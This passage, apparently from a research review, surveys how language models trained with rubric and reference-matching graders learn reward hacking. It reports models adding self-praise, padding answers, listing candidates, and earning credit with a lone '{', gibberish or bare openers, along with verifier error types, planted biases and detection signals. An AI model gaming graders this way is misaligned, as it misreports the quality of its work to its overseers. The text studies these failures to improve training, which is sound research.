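The rates in *ImpossibleRubrics* and *PReMISE* are best read as measures of how easily someone could exploit a rubric. The attacker sees the rubric and is told to exploit it, which is a harder test than ordinary use. A model answering a benchmark question usually doesn't see the rubric and has no reason to write a bad answer, so the rates don't estimate how often a typical high-scoring answer is bad. They aren't upper limits either, since a better attacker might succeed more often.

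Qin and colleagues also ran a small test without an attacker. A Claude Opus model wrote rubrics for 18 of the hard tasks, and a Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers for each task without seeing the rubric. On five tasks, none of the answers was honest. The top-scoring answer was honest on all of the other 13. Across all 18 tasks, the top-scoring answer violated the certificate 28% of the time, compared with 44% for an answer chosen at random.

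A rubric that an attacker can defeat may therefore still be useful for choosing among a few ordinary answers. Training is a more demanding use, because a model may learn from the scores to exploit a rubric it has never read.

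## What models learn when trained against rubric graders

Two groups that trained models on rubrics in 2025 saw their models start to praise their own answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, using more than 10,000 rubrics. Early in training, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and rewards spiked so sharply that further training was useless. The researchers reviewed answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a filter for two habits: opening with praise for the user's question ("This is a great question") and adding a note on how good or complete the answer was.

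He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) saw something similar in *AdvancedIF*, when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions under an all-must-pass rule. The model began to add lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" In one sample, the user wants five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, about half of them with fruit or vegetables. After each joke, the model lists the requirements it meets, for example that it mentions the number 5 and includes a carrot. Then it revises one joke and reprints the whole set, several times. In another, a party invitation may contain only five exclamation points, and the model counts them below the invitation and rewrites it over and over.

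Many of these notes are true, such as the one saying that the joke mentions the number 5, and may help the judge find the relevant content. But a judge that accepts the notes without checking them will also accept false ones, which are easier to write than a good joke. The notes also repeat the criteria almost word for word, so giving credit for them closely resembles keyword crediting.

Both groups give examples but no rates, so they show that the habit existed but not how common it was. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes the same habit in a newer model, whose answers claim to be correct or to comply with the rubric, and a judge that can give such answers high scores. At a late checkpoint, all eight answers got full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts. Some of those answers may have deserved it, but either way the model could learn nothing more from the rubric on these prompts.

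### How much of the new credit is undeserved

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times to separate real improvement from verifier errors. Each run used either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, and either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). All other settings were the same.

Every 25 steps, the training verifier graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but had no influence on training. The researchers then calculated the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

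$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous one. $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion.

Suppose the verifier first gives an answer about ice credit only for the density. At the next checkpoint it also gives credit for the expansion (3 points) and the lattice (2 points), but all three panel members judge that the answer never mentions a lattice. The exploitation rate for this prompt is 2 of the 5 newly credited points, or 40%. If one panel member had accepted the lattice credit, the rate would be zero.

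| Verifier in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger models were no less prone to this. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger models higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

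The rate could have risen even if the model learned no new way to earn undeserved credit. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next even when a model has stopped improving, so a criterion can count as newly credited because of a chance change in wording or inconsistent verdicts from the verifier. Early in training, real improvements make these cases a smaller share of the newly credited criteria. Once the improvements run out, that share could grow and raise the rate.

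The scores are better evidence that something went wrong. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, which neither the panel nor the training verifier graded, also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so its scores can't show faults that rubrics tend to leave out. Frontier judges that saw no rubric mostly preferred the untrained model, even to the one trained with the strong verifier.

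The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on roughly 3,000 criteria per domain that human experts had also judged, using other rubrics and answers from GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with the experts by the F1 score averaged over passes and fails, on a scale of 0 to 100. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80 in both domains, and so did GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These results support calling GPT-4o-mini the weak verifier, but they give no reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B when the two disagree. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes, which would make the rate too high. But the rate also leaves out every wrong credit that at least one panel member also gave, which lowers it.

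Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case. It proposes hiding random criteria during training as a remedy, and also trains models without the remedy for comparison. GPT-4o-mini was again the verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers as a stronger judge. On the hard part of HealthBench, both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose until about step 240. After that, GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while Claude's declined from its peak of 31.2%. On a set of science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all in the model's favor, and it wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of criteria. This is not a fully independent replication, because some of these researchers also work at Scale AI and their training rubrics came from the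 same collection, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to the older Qwen2.5 models.

### What the verifiers got wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read the verifier's and the panel's explanations and summarized each error in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the summaries by error type. The examples in this table are invented.

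| Type of error | Share | What the criterion requires | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is missing | 32.9% | Says that water expands as it freezes and that this lowers its density | "Water expands as it freezes." |
| Too few items | about 3% | Names three other substances that expand on freezing | "Bismuth and gallium do this too." |
| The claim is never stated | 17.9% | States that ice is less dense than liquid water | "Ice stays at the top of a pond." |
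| A required reason, contrast or qualifier is missing | 16.6% | Says that water, unlike most substances, is less dense as a solid | "Water is less dense as a solid." |
| A different concept is accepted | about 8% | Says that the molecules form an open lattice | "The molecules form hydrogen bonds." |
| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States that water is densest at about 4 °C | "The density of water depends on its temperature." |

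The first two types make up 36.0% of the cases, the next two 34.6% and the last two 29.4%.

Only the last type, about a fifth of the errors, is clearly keyword crediting. When the verifier accepts hydrogen bonds for a lattice, it is interpreting meaning too loosely, not matching words. Crediting a claim the answer never states is even further from word matching, because the verifier fills in the missing claim itself. The compound cases are harder to classify. The answer meets part of the criterion, so the verifier has mostly failed to check the rest, although finding half of the expected words may have made it stop.

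None of the six types is form-only satisfaction. The panel would accept such answers too, so the exploitation rate would miss them.

The grading prompt had told the verifier to check every part of a criterion and to fail it if any part was missing. The verifier's most common error was still passing compound criteria that were only partly met, so better instructions probably wouldn't have fixed the problem. Splitting each of these criteria in two might fix it, since the verifier would then have to judge each half separately.

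The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was similar in medicine and science. It was also similar for both verifiers, even though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. The model apparently wrote more and more text of the kind that verifiers already tended to misjudge, rather than discovering a single trick. However, the exact share of each error type depends on how the errors were described by GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel whose verdicts defined what counted as an error.

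### How the answers changed

The most visible change was that answers got longer. With the weak verifier, the average medical answer became 4.1 times as long and the average science answer 2.4 times as long. With the strong verifier, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long.

The model also improved most on criteria that were easy to learn to meet. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the share of criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% for safety disclaimers and from 21.1% to 33.7% for specific factual statements, but fell from 59.4% to 53.0% for criteria that forbid something. A reminder to see a doctor fits almost any medical question, but a specific fact helps with only a few, and the model has to know it.

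When Yang and colleagues trained without their remedy, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and lists of placeholders, which met criteria about structure but had little content. On the science questions, every late answer reached the length limit.

Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small Qwen3 model on instruction-following prompts from He and colleagues. The model's average rubric score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens. This is probably because these rubrics check things like length limits and forbidden content, so padding can lose points, which it rarely does on medical rubrics.

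### A signal for when to stop training

In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training verifier's score was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so it never gave a reason to stop earlier. The panel did, but grading every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. The researchers therefore looked for a signal in the trained model's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. They compute it at each checkpoint as follows:

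1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Measure how likely the model finds these answers with the rubric still in the prompt, as an average log-probability per token.
3. Measure the same thing for the same answers without the rubric in the prompt.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

$$\Delta_t = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

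The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less likely without the rubric than with it. If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. If the model starts learning to exploit the verifier's errors instead, it drifts away from those answers and the gap stops closing.

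This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's standard they were. On medical prompts, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Its score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. With the weak verifier, the model never scored above about 0.38 without seeing the rubric, so hundreds of training steps improved its score far less than pasting the rubric into the prompt did.

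The gap tracked the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and always peaked within 100 steps of it. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, both peaked at the same step for the 7B model (step 250) and the 14B model (step 200). For the 32B model, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training verifier's peak. The benefit is small because the panel's score declined only slightly after its peak.

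Longer answers don't explain the result. Answers grew most with the weak verifier, and that is where the gap stopped closing.

The signal compares the model with its own reading of the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover. It is also subject to Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record alone can't reveal wrongly accepted answers. If the model misread a criterion in the same way as the verifier, the gap would keep closing while the answers got worse.

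### A bias planted on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which of the judge's biases the model will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

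where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score from 0 to 1. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a certain feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer that deserves 0.4 but has the feature therefore gets 0.9 and beats an answer that deserves 0.8 and lacks it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench, and planted one of four biases in each run, for eight runs in total. The lexical bias rewarded "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, and closing phrases with "feel free" on HealthBench. The other three biases rewarded a polite or well-wishing tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format.

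A bias counted as discovered at the first step where the average bonus reached about 0.1 and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers, set between 15% and 30%. The final estimate was the step that came up most often across 12 combinations of these thresholds.

They also measured how far each bias overlapped with good answers during the first 60 steps, before the model had exploited any of the biases. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer has it. If 10% of bad answers have the feature, a ratio of 1.09 means that 10.8% of good answers have it, and 0.53 means that 5.6% do.

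| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical ("empower") | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical ("feel free") | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature overlapped more with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a feature spreads along with the good answers even before the model responds to the bonus itself. The pattern doesn't hold across datasets. The "empower" bias had the highest overlap ratio of all, but the model took longer to find it than either "feel free" or the polite tone on HealthBench.

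This is weak evidence for a general rule. With three biases per dataset, two random orderings would fit the pattern one time in 36. The ratio is also noisy. When the researchers repeated the "feel free" run with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, the ratios were 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87, a spread about as large as the difference between the lexical and tone biases on HealthBench. More clearly, larger bonuses led to earlier discovery, at steps 133, 91 and 70, respectively.

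Once the model had found the "feel free" closing, it spread quickly. With the standard bonus, the share of top-scoring answers that used it passed 20% at step 93 and 60% at step 111. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Qwen3-4B could produce the closing every time when asked but managed the format only 66% of the time, so the format probably spread slowly because it was hard to write.

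In the remaining two runs (tone bias on VerInstruct and format bias on HealthBench), the model never found the bias. The researchers suspect that the features were too rare in those runs, since training can only reinforce what a model already writes occasionally.

### What the planted words cost

Besides adding a few words to responses, the bonus affected benchmark scores. This table shows scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for models trained on VerInstruct, and scores on HealthBench for models trained on HealthBench.

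| Model | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with the lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Trained with the self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The "empower" bias left the model worse at following instructions than before training. The "feel free" bias erased about two thirds of the gain on health questions. Self-praise did the most harm to both instruction following and health answers, even though the model learned it last. These are single training runs, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance.

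The damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers to general questions. The "empower" model scored 9.5, and the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the habits that the biased training produced.

Because the training step at which the model discovered each bias was known, detectors could also be tested. An LLM agent searched the training log, which included prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It placed the start of the lexical biases at step 132 on VerInstruct and step 86 on HealthBench, close to the actual steps of 116 and 91. A simpler monitor, which read a fixed sample of answers and the reasoning behind them, flagged nothing in the three HealthBench runs where the model had found the bias. A single answer that ends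 with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when early answers are compared with late ones.

### From planted biases to natural ones

Planting a bias in the judge establishes cause and effect, which observing an ordinary run can't do, because the researchers know exactly what the judge overvalues and can change the size of the bonus or remove it. The results show that a small model can find an arbitrary preference for a few words in about 100 steps, without any hint that it exists, and lose real ability as a result.

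CHERRL's experiments with planted biases don't show how often judges have such biases naturally or how strong the natural ones are. A flat bonus worth half the rubric's full range is a very large bias. Natural biases are probably smaller, may depend on the question and can occur together. Smaller planted bonuses took longer to find, so a natural bias might stay hidden for a whole training run. The ordinary judge in CHERRL must also have biases, since "clean" only means that its score includes no bonus. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from this judge's by 0.095 on average.

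Keyword crediting differs from the lexical bias in that the rewarded words come from the criteria themselves, whereas "empower" had nothing to do with the rubrics. Good answers use those criteria words anyway, so their overlap with quality should be much higher than any in the table. If the pattern within each dataset carries over, a model would find these words sooner than it found "feel free". They would also be harder to notice in the training log, because an answer about ice is supposed to mention density.

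## What models learn when trained against reference-matching graders

Checking whether an answer agrees with a reference seems easier than grading it against a rubric. For mathematics, developers often use a program with fixed rules to make this comparison. Such a program almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct ones written in forms that nobody anticipated. A language model used as the verifier recognizes more of those forms, but a model trained against it may find worthless outputs that the verifier accepts.

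### Correct answers that the rules reject

The share of correct answers that matching programs reject depends on the program and the subject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular programs on the answers of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. About 99% or more of the mathematics answers that the programs accepted were correct. The simplest program, which mostly compares strings, accepted 86% of correct mathematics answers on average and 78% on the hardest of four datasets. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, averaged 92% and 93%. On general science questions, the three programs accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

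In one case, the rules rejected 45° because the reference was π/4, which is the same angle. Mismatches like this become more common as models improve, because they solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 mathematics answers that another program had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with the 14% of correct answers that the simplest program in the other study missed. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

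### What wrong rejections do to training

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems, with eight responses to each. Early in training, the matching program marked all eight responses wrong on 50% of the problems. When language models rechecked its verdicts, that share fell to 35%. On the 15% of problems that made up the difference, Qwen had produced a right answer but learned nothing from it, because all eight responses got the same reward.

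Xu and colleagues then trained a small model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject, which added 6% overhead to training. On a benchmark chosen for answers that are hard to match, the trained Qwen model's score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Its average over four benchmarks rose by 2.6 points, but nearly all of that came from this one benchmark. The average of the other three rose only from 49.5% to 49.7%, though a rule-based program graded them and may have missed some of the improvement. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 1.6 points on those three. The rules were also known to fail on the training problems, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

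In a similar experiment, Huang and colleagues had an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters recheck answers that rule-based matching had rejected. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and the gap did not close with longer training. Random errors should mostly slow learning, so the lasting gap suggests that the errors of rule-based matching do more than slow it.

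Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a grader that rejected every correct answer containing a common formatting code. The model stopped using the code and became about as accurate as one trained with an error-free grader.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe a model that found no such way around the rejections. Their judge had no answer key and rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of new questions of this kind. When the researchers blocked that reply, it got 94% of them right, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals. Changing just those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusals from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. A reference-guided grader could presumably teach the same habit if its references were wrong for a whole category.

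### A more accurate verifier that a model learned to fool

Huang and colleagues also trained their small verifier on about 20,000 graded examples, which made it a better grader by the usual test. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%.

When they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the reward surged after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's grades for the same model fell steeply towards the end. The model had discovered that the verifier would accept a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. The same thing happened on two other training sets:

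| Training set | Before training | Rules only | Rules and retrained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out the later collapse. On science, the model ended up slightly worse than before training.

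Testing a verifier on fake answers doesn't reliably predict what will happen in training. The retrained verifier accepted meaningless symbols 29.5% of the time and the original 23.6%, yet the model trained against the original never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model wasn't strong enough to find it, but with so few runs, the result could also have been luck.

They recommend verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out reasoning, which a fake answer could steer. xVerify, one such verifier, accepted almost none of the fakes, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. But Qwen2.5-72B, which does reason first, also accepted only 1.2% of the fakes on average, so skipping the reasoning can't fully explain xVerify's low acceptance rate.

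*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a training run in which the same Qwen2.5-72B, despite that low rate, consistently rewarded responses that had degenerated into bare openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge was comparing the responses with a reference solution. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the LLM judge in the verifier wrongly gave it credit.

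### One run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes the most fully documented case, which began by accident. Its 16 training runs combined four models with four mixtures of mathematics, question answering and practice in declining unanswerable questions. For question answering, GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, using SimpleQA's long grading prompt. The response received a reward of 1 if GPT-4o graded it "correct" and 0 otherwise.

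In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95%. SimpleQA's questions were not in the training data, but GPT-4o graded the answers to both sets. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

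Su then checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the model's answers, up from 5.3% before training, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words, compared with 8.0% before. The post doesn't explain why the judged accuracy in this sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though both rates are far above the starting point.

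The share of accepted answers with no match to the reference's words rose from 12% before training to 85% after. Matching words can miss correct answers that are phrased differently, but this increase is too large for paraphrasing to explain. The judge was also consistent, since five repeat gradings of the same answers all gave results between 32% and 34%.

The look of the answers had changed. They were longer, with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run. To test whether such formatting alone could sway the judge, Su had GPT-4o add structure to existing answers without changing their content, then graded them again. Su repeated the rewriting with a second OpenAI model. The table shows the percentage judged correct.

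| Model and test | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on a mixture, SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on a mixture, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

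Su concludes that GPT-4o is biased towards structured answers, and that the exploiting model gained little from rewriting because it already used the style the judge scores highest. Three of the model's four results fit that explanation, but on SimpleQA it gained 10 points from GPT-4o's rewriting, almost as much as the other models did.

A simpler possible explanation for part of the gains is that the rewriting models corrected some answers despite their instructions. Both contain much more factual knowledge than a model with 4 billion parameters. Su doesn't report checking the rewritten answers against the references, which would have settled this. The evidence that the judge gave wrong credit is therefore stronger than the evidence that formatting alone caused it.

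Su replaced the grading prompt with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers are equivalent, and removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. Many later runs showed no exploitation. This is encouraging, but 15 of the 16 runs with the old prompt had shown none either. If each run had a 1-in-16 chance of exploitation, ten runs would all be free of it 52% of the time even without a better grader. It would take 47 runs to bring that probability below 5%.

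We can't estimate from a single run how often such exploitation happens. But this run shows that giving a judge the reference answer isn't enough to prevent it, since GPT-4o had the reference each time it accepted a response that didn't contain that answer.

### Which accepted errors spread

A lone "{", the word "Solution" and a "Key context" section can all be used on any question. By the shared-parameter argument of Li and colleagues, that makes them likely to spread, and their paper also estimates when this happens. Suppose the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on a share $u$ of questions, and the model currently earns a reward on a share $V$ of its attempts. On questions where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, its reward is $1-V$ above average. On the rest, it is $V$ below. If the model is equally likely to give this answer everywhere, and every question influences the others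 equally, the net push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

A wrong answer that earns credit on 30% of questions therefore becomes more common while the model's success rate is below 30%, and less common once the rate is higher. An answer that always earns credit never becomes less common. Other influences are of similar size, so this one indicates the direction of change but doesn't determine the final result.

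Two repairs to a verifier can remove the same number of errors and have very different effects on training. Li and colleagues built a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each multiplication problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. The model reached 98.7% accuracy when they removed the shared error before training, but 90.9% when they removed the specific errors instead. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap from 8 points to 38. The reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it could not be used to tell which repair had worked better.

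Their model has about 100,000 parameters and the wrong answers were planted, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to language models. The learning rate also matters a great deal, because at the highest rates even errors accepted on only a few problems spread. But the result for narrow errors agrees with Yue and Vance's finding that a language model memorized a wrongly rewarded answer to one question and did not carry it to others.

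An error can also spread when the accepted wrong answers differ from problem to problem. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the grader accepted any number within a fixed relative error of the reference, so a rough estimate could earn credit on every problem. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and learning stalled. Accuracy was even lower when the grader accepted only numbers on one side of the reference, although this allowed fewer errors. The model probably learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

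### Learning to list answers

The most direct evidence that models can learn to list many answers comes from training them to search the web. In preliminary experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), the model wrote very long answers to increase its chance of including the right one. The paper calls the reward "exact match", but this tactic could only have worked if the rule accepted any answer that contained the reference. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), however, a strict exact-match rule produced shorter responses and worse results than either containment or word overlap.

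*MaskSearch* (2025) reports that a model went from padding to listing. The first reward was the share of the reference's words that appeared in the answer, and the model padded its answers with irrelevant information. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R = \text{recall} - 0.2\,\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2\frac{L}{8L_0},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer and $L_0$ the length of the reference. The answers became much shorter, but the model began to list candidates within the limit. The formula makes this easy to understand, because an answer can be eight times as long as the reference at no cost. With a one-word reference and eight equally likely one-word candidates, naming one earns 0.125 on average and naming all eight earns 1. Even with sixteen candidates, the full list earns 0.8.

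Training with rewards from an LLM judge that saw the reference improved the results by 34.7 and 19.5 points over the two word-based rewards. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the judge's rewards and the final scores, so the comparison favors the model trained on its verdicts. *MaskSearch* gives no figure for how often the model listed answers under any of the rewards.

A model trained to write critiques, with human critiques as the reference, behaved similarly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that rewarding recall taught the model to write far too many critiques. After a switch to a score that also counts precision, the model eventually learned to repeat identical critiques.

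*LongTraceRL* (2026) is weaker evidence. It gave a model partial credit for mentioning relevant names even when the final answer was wrong, and concluded that this pushed the model towards listing names. Average benchmark scores fell from 59.0 to 57.1. But the model earned less credit for names than one that received this credit only when its answer was correct. If it had learned to list names successfully, it would have earned more.

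The best measurements come from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). Its models cite some of ten features, such as the user's role, to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. A program can calculate exactly which features determined the decision, so the researchers know the true quality of every explanation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this program as an exact grader and against seven kinds of deliberately degraded graders. The table shows four of the runs, all starting from a true score of 0.731.

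| What earned the reward | Training grader's final score | True score | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing the right features and no others | 0.838 | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Citing the right features, extra ones free | 0.974 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |

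The model learned to list more features when trained with either of the two graders that ignored extra ones. In one explanation from late in training, it cited eight features when only three mattered. If the three were among the eight, recall is perfect but $F_1$ is about 0.55. The explanations got shorter (from 70 words to 60 with the recall reward) while the lists grew, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

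The reward for the decision alone failed differently, because the model almost always got the decision right and so had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. Using an LLM judge to pick out the cited features did no measurable harm, and the final true score was 0.865.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The recall reward again led to longer lists and lower true scores. The reward for citing enough features also lowered true scores again, but only by 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 originally, and they couldn't find out why. They also conclude that, for the same amount of error in ranking explanations, graders that score too high do more harm than graders that score too low. This conclusion depends on an adjustment for steps without a learning signal. Without that adjustment, the recall reward and 15% random noise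 had similar effects: their ranking errors were similar before training, and both left the model with a true score between 0.65 and 0.69.

However, these lists contain reasons, not rival answers to a question. There is little direct evidence that a model can learn to pass an LLM judge with a single reference answer by listing rival answers. The models that fooled such judges used other tricks. In Su's run, more listing should have made the reference answer appear more often, but it didn't. There is even less evidence for hedging, since none of these studies reports a model that learned to earn credit by being vague.

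## The same responses graded with and without a rubric

When a rubric-guided judge gives wrong credit, a holistic judge might have made the same mistake. Several studies from 2026 test this by having both grade the same responses. They disagree about which kind of judge is better, largely because the responses differ from study to study.

### Answers from a model trained on rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 500 medical prompts before and after the model was trained with the strong verifier. The three frontier models on their panel picked the better answer to each prompt, first with the rubric and then without it. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without it.

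The exploitation rate misses this problem, because here the panel itself applied the rubric and still favored answers that it otherwise considered worse.

On 432 of the prompts, the panel's majority vote produced a winner both times:

| | Untrained model wins without rubric | Trained model wins without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model wins with rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained model wins with rubric | 304 | 69 |

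Grading with and without the rubric gave the same verdict on only 28% of these prompts. The rubric verdict barely predicted the other one. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 86% of the prompts where the rubric favored that model, and on 82% of those where the rubric favored the trained model.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

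| Dimension | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness is the only dimension that improved, and it is what the rubrics mostly reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. Only 3.6% of the weight required the judge to check whether the answer was true. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and prohibition criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

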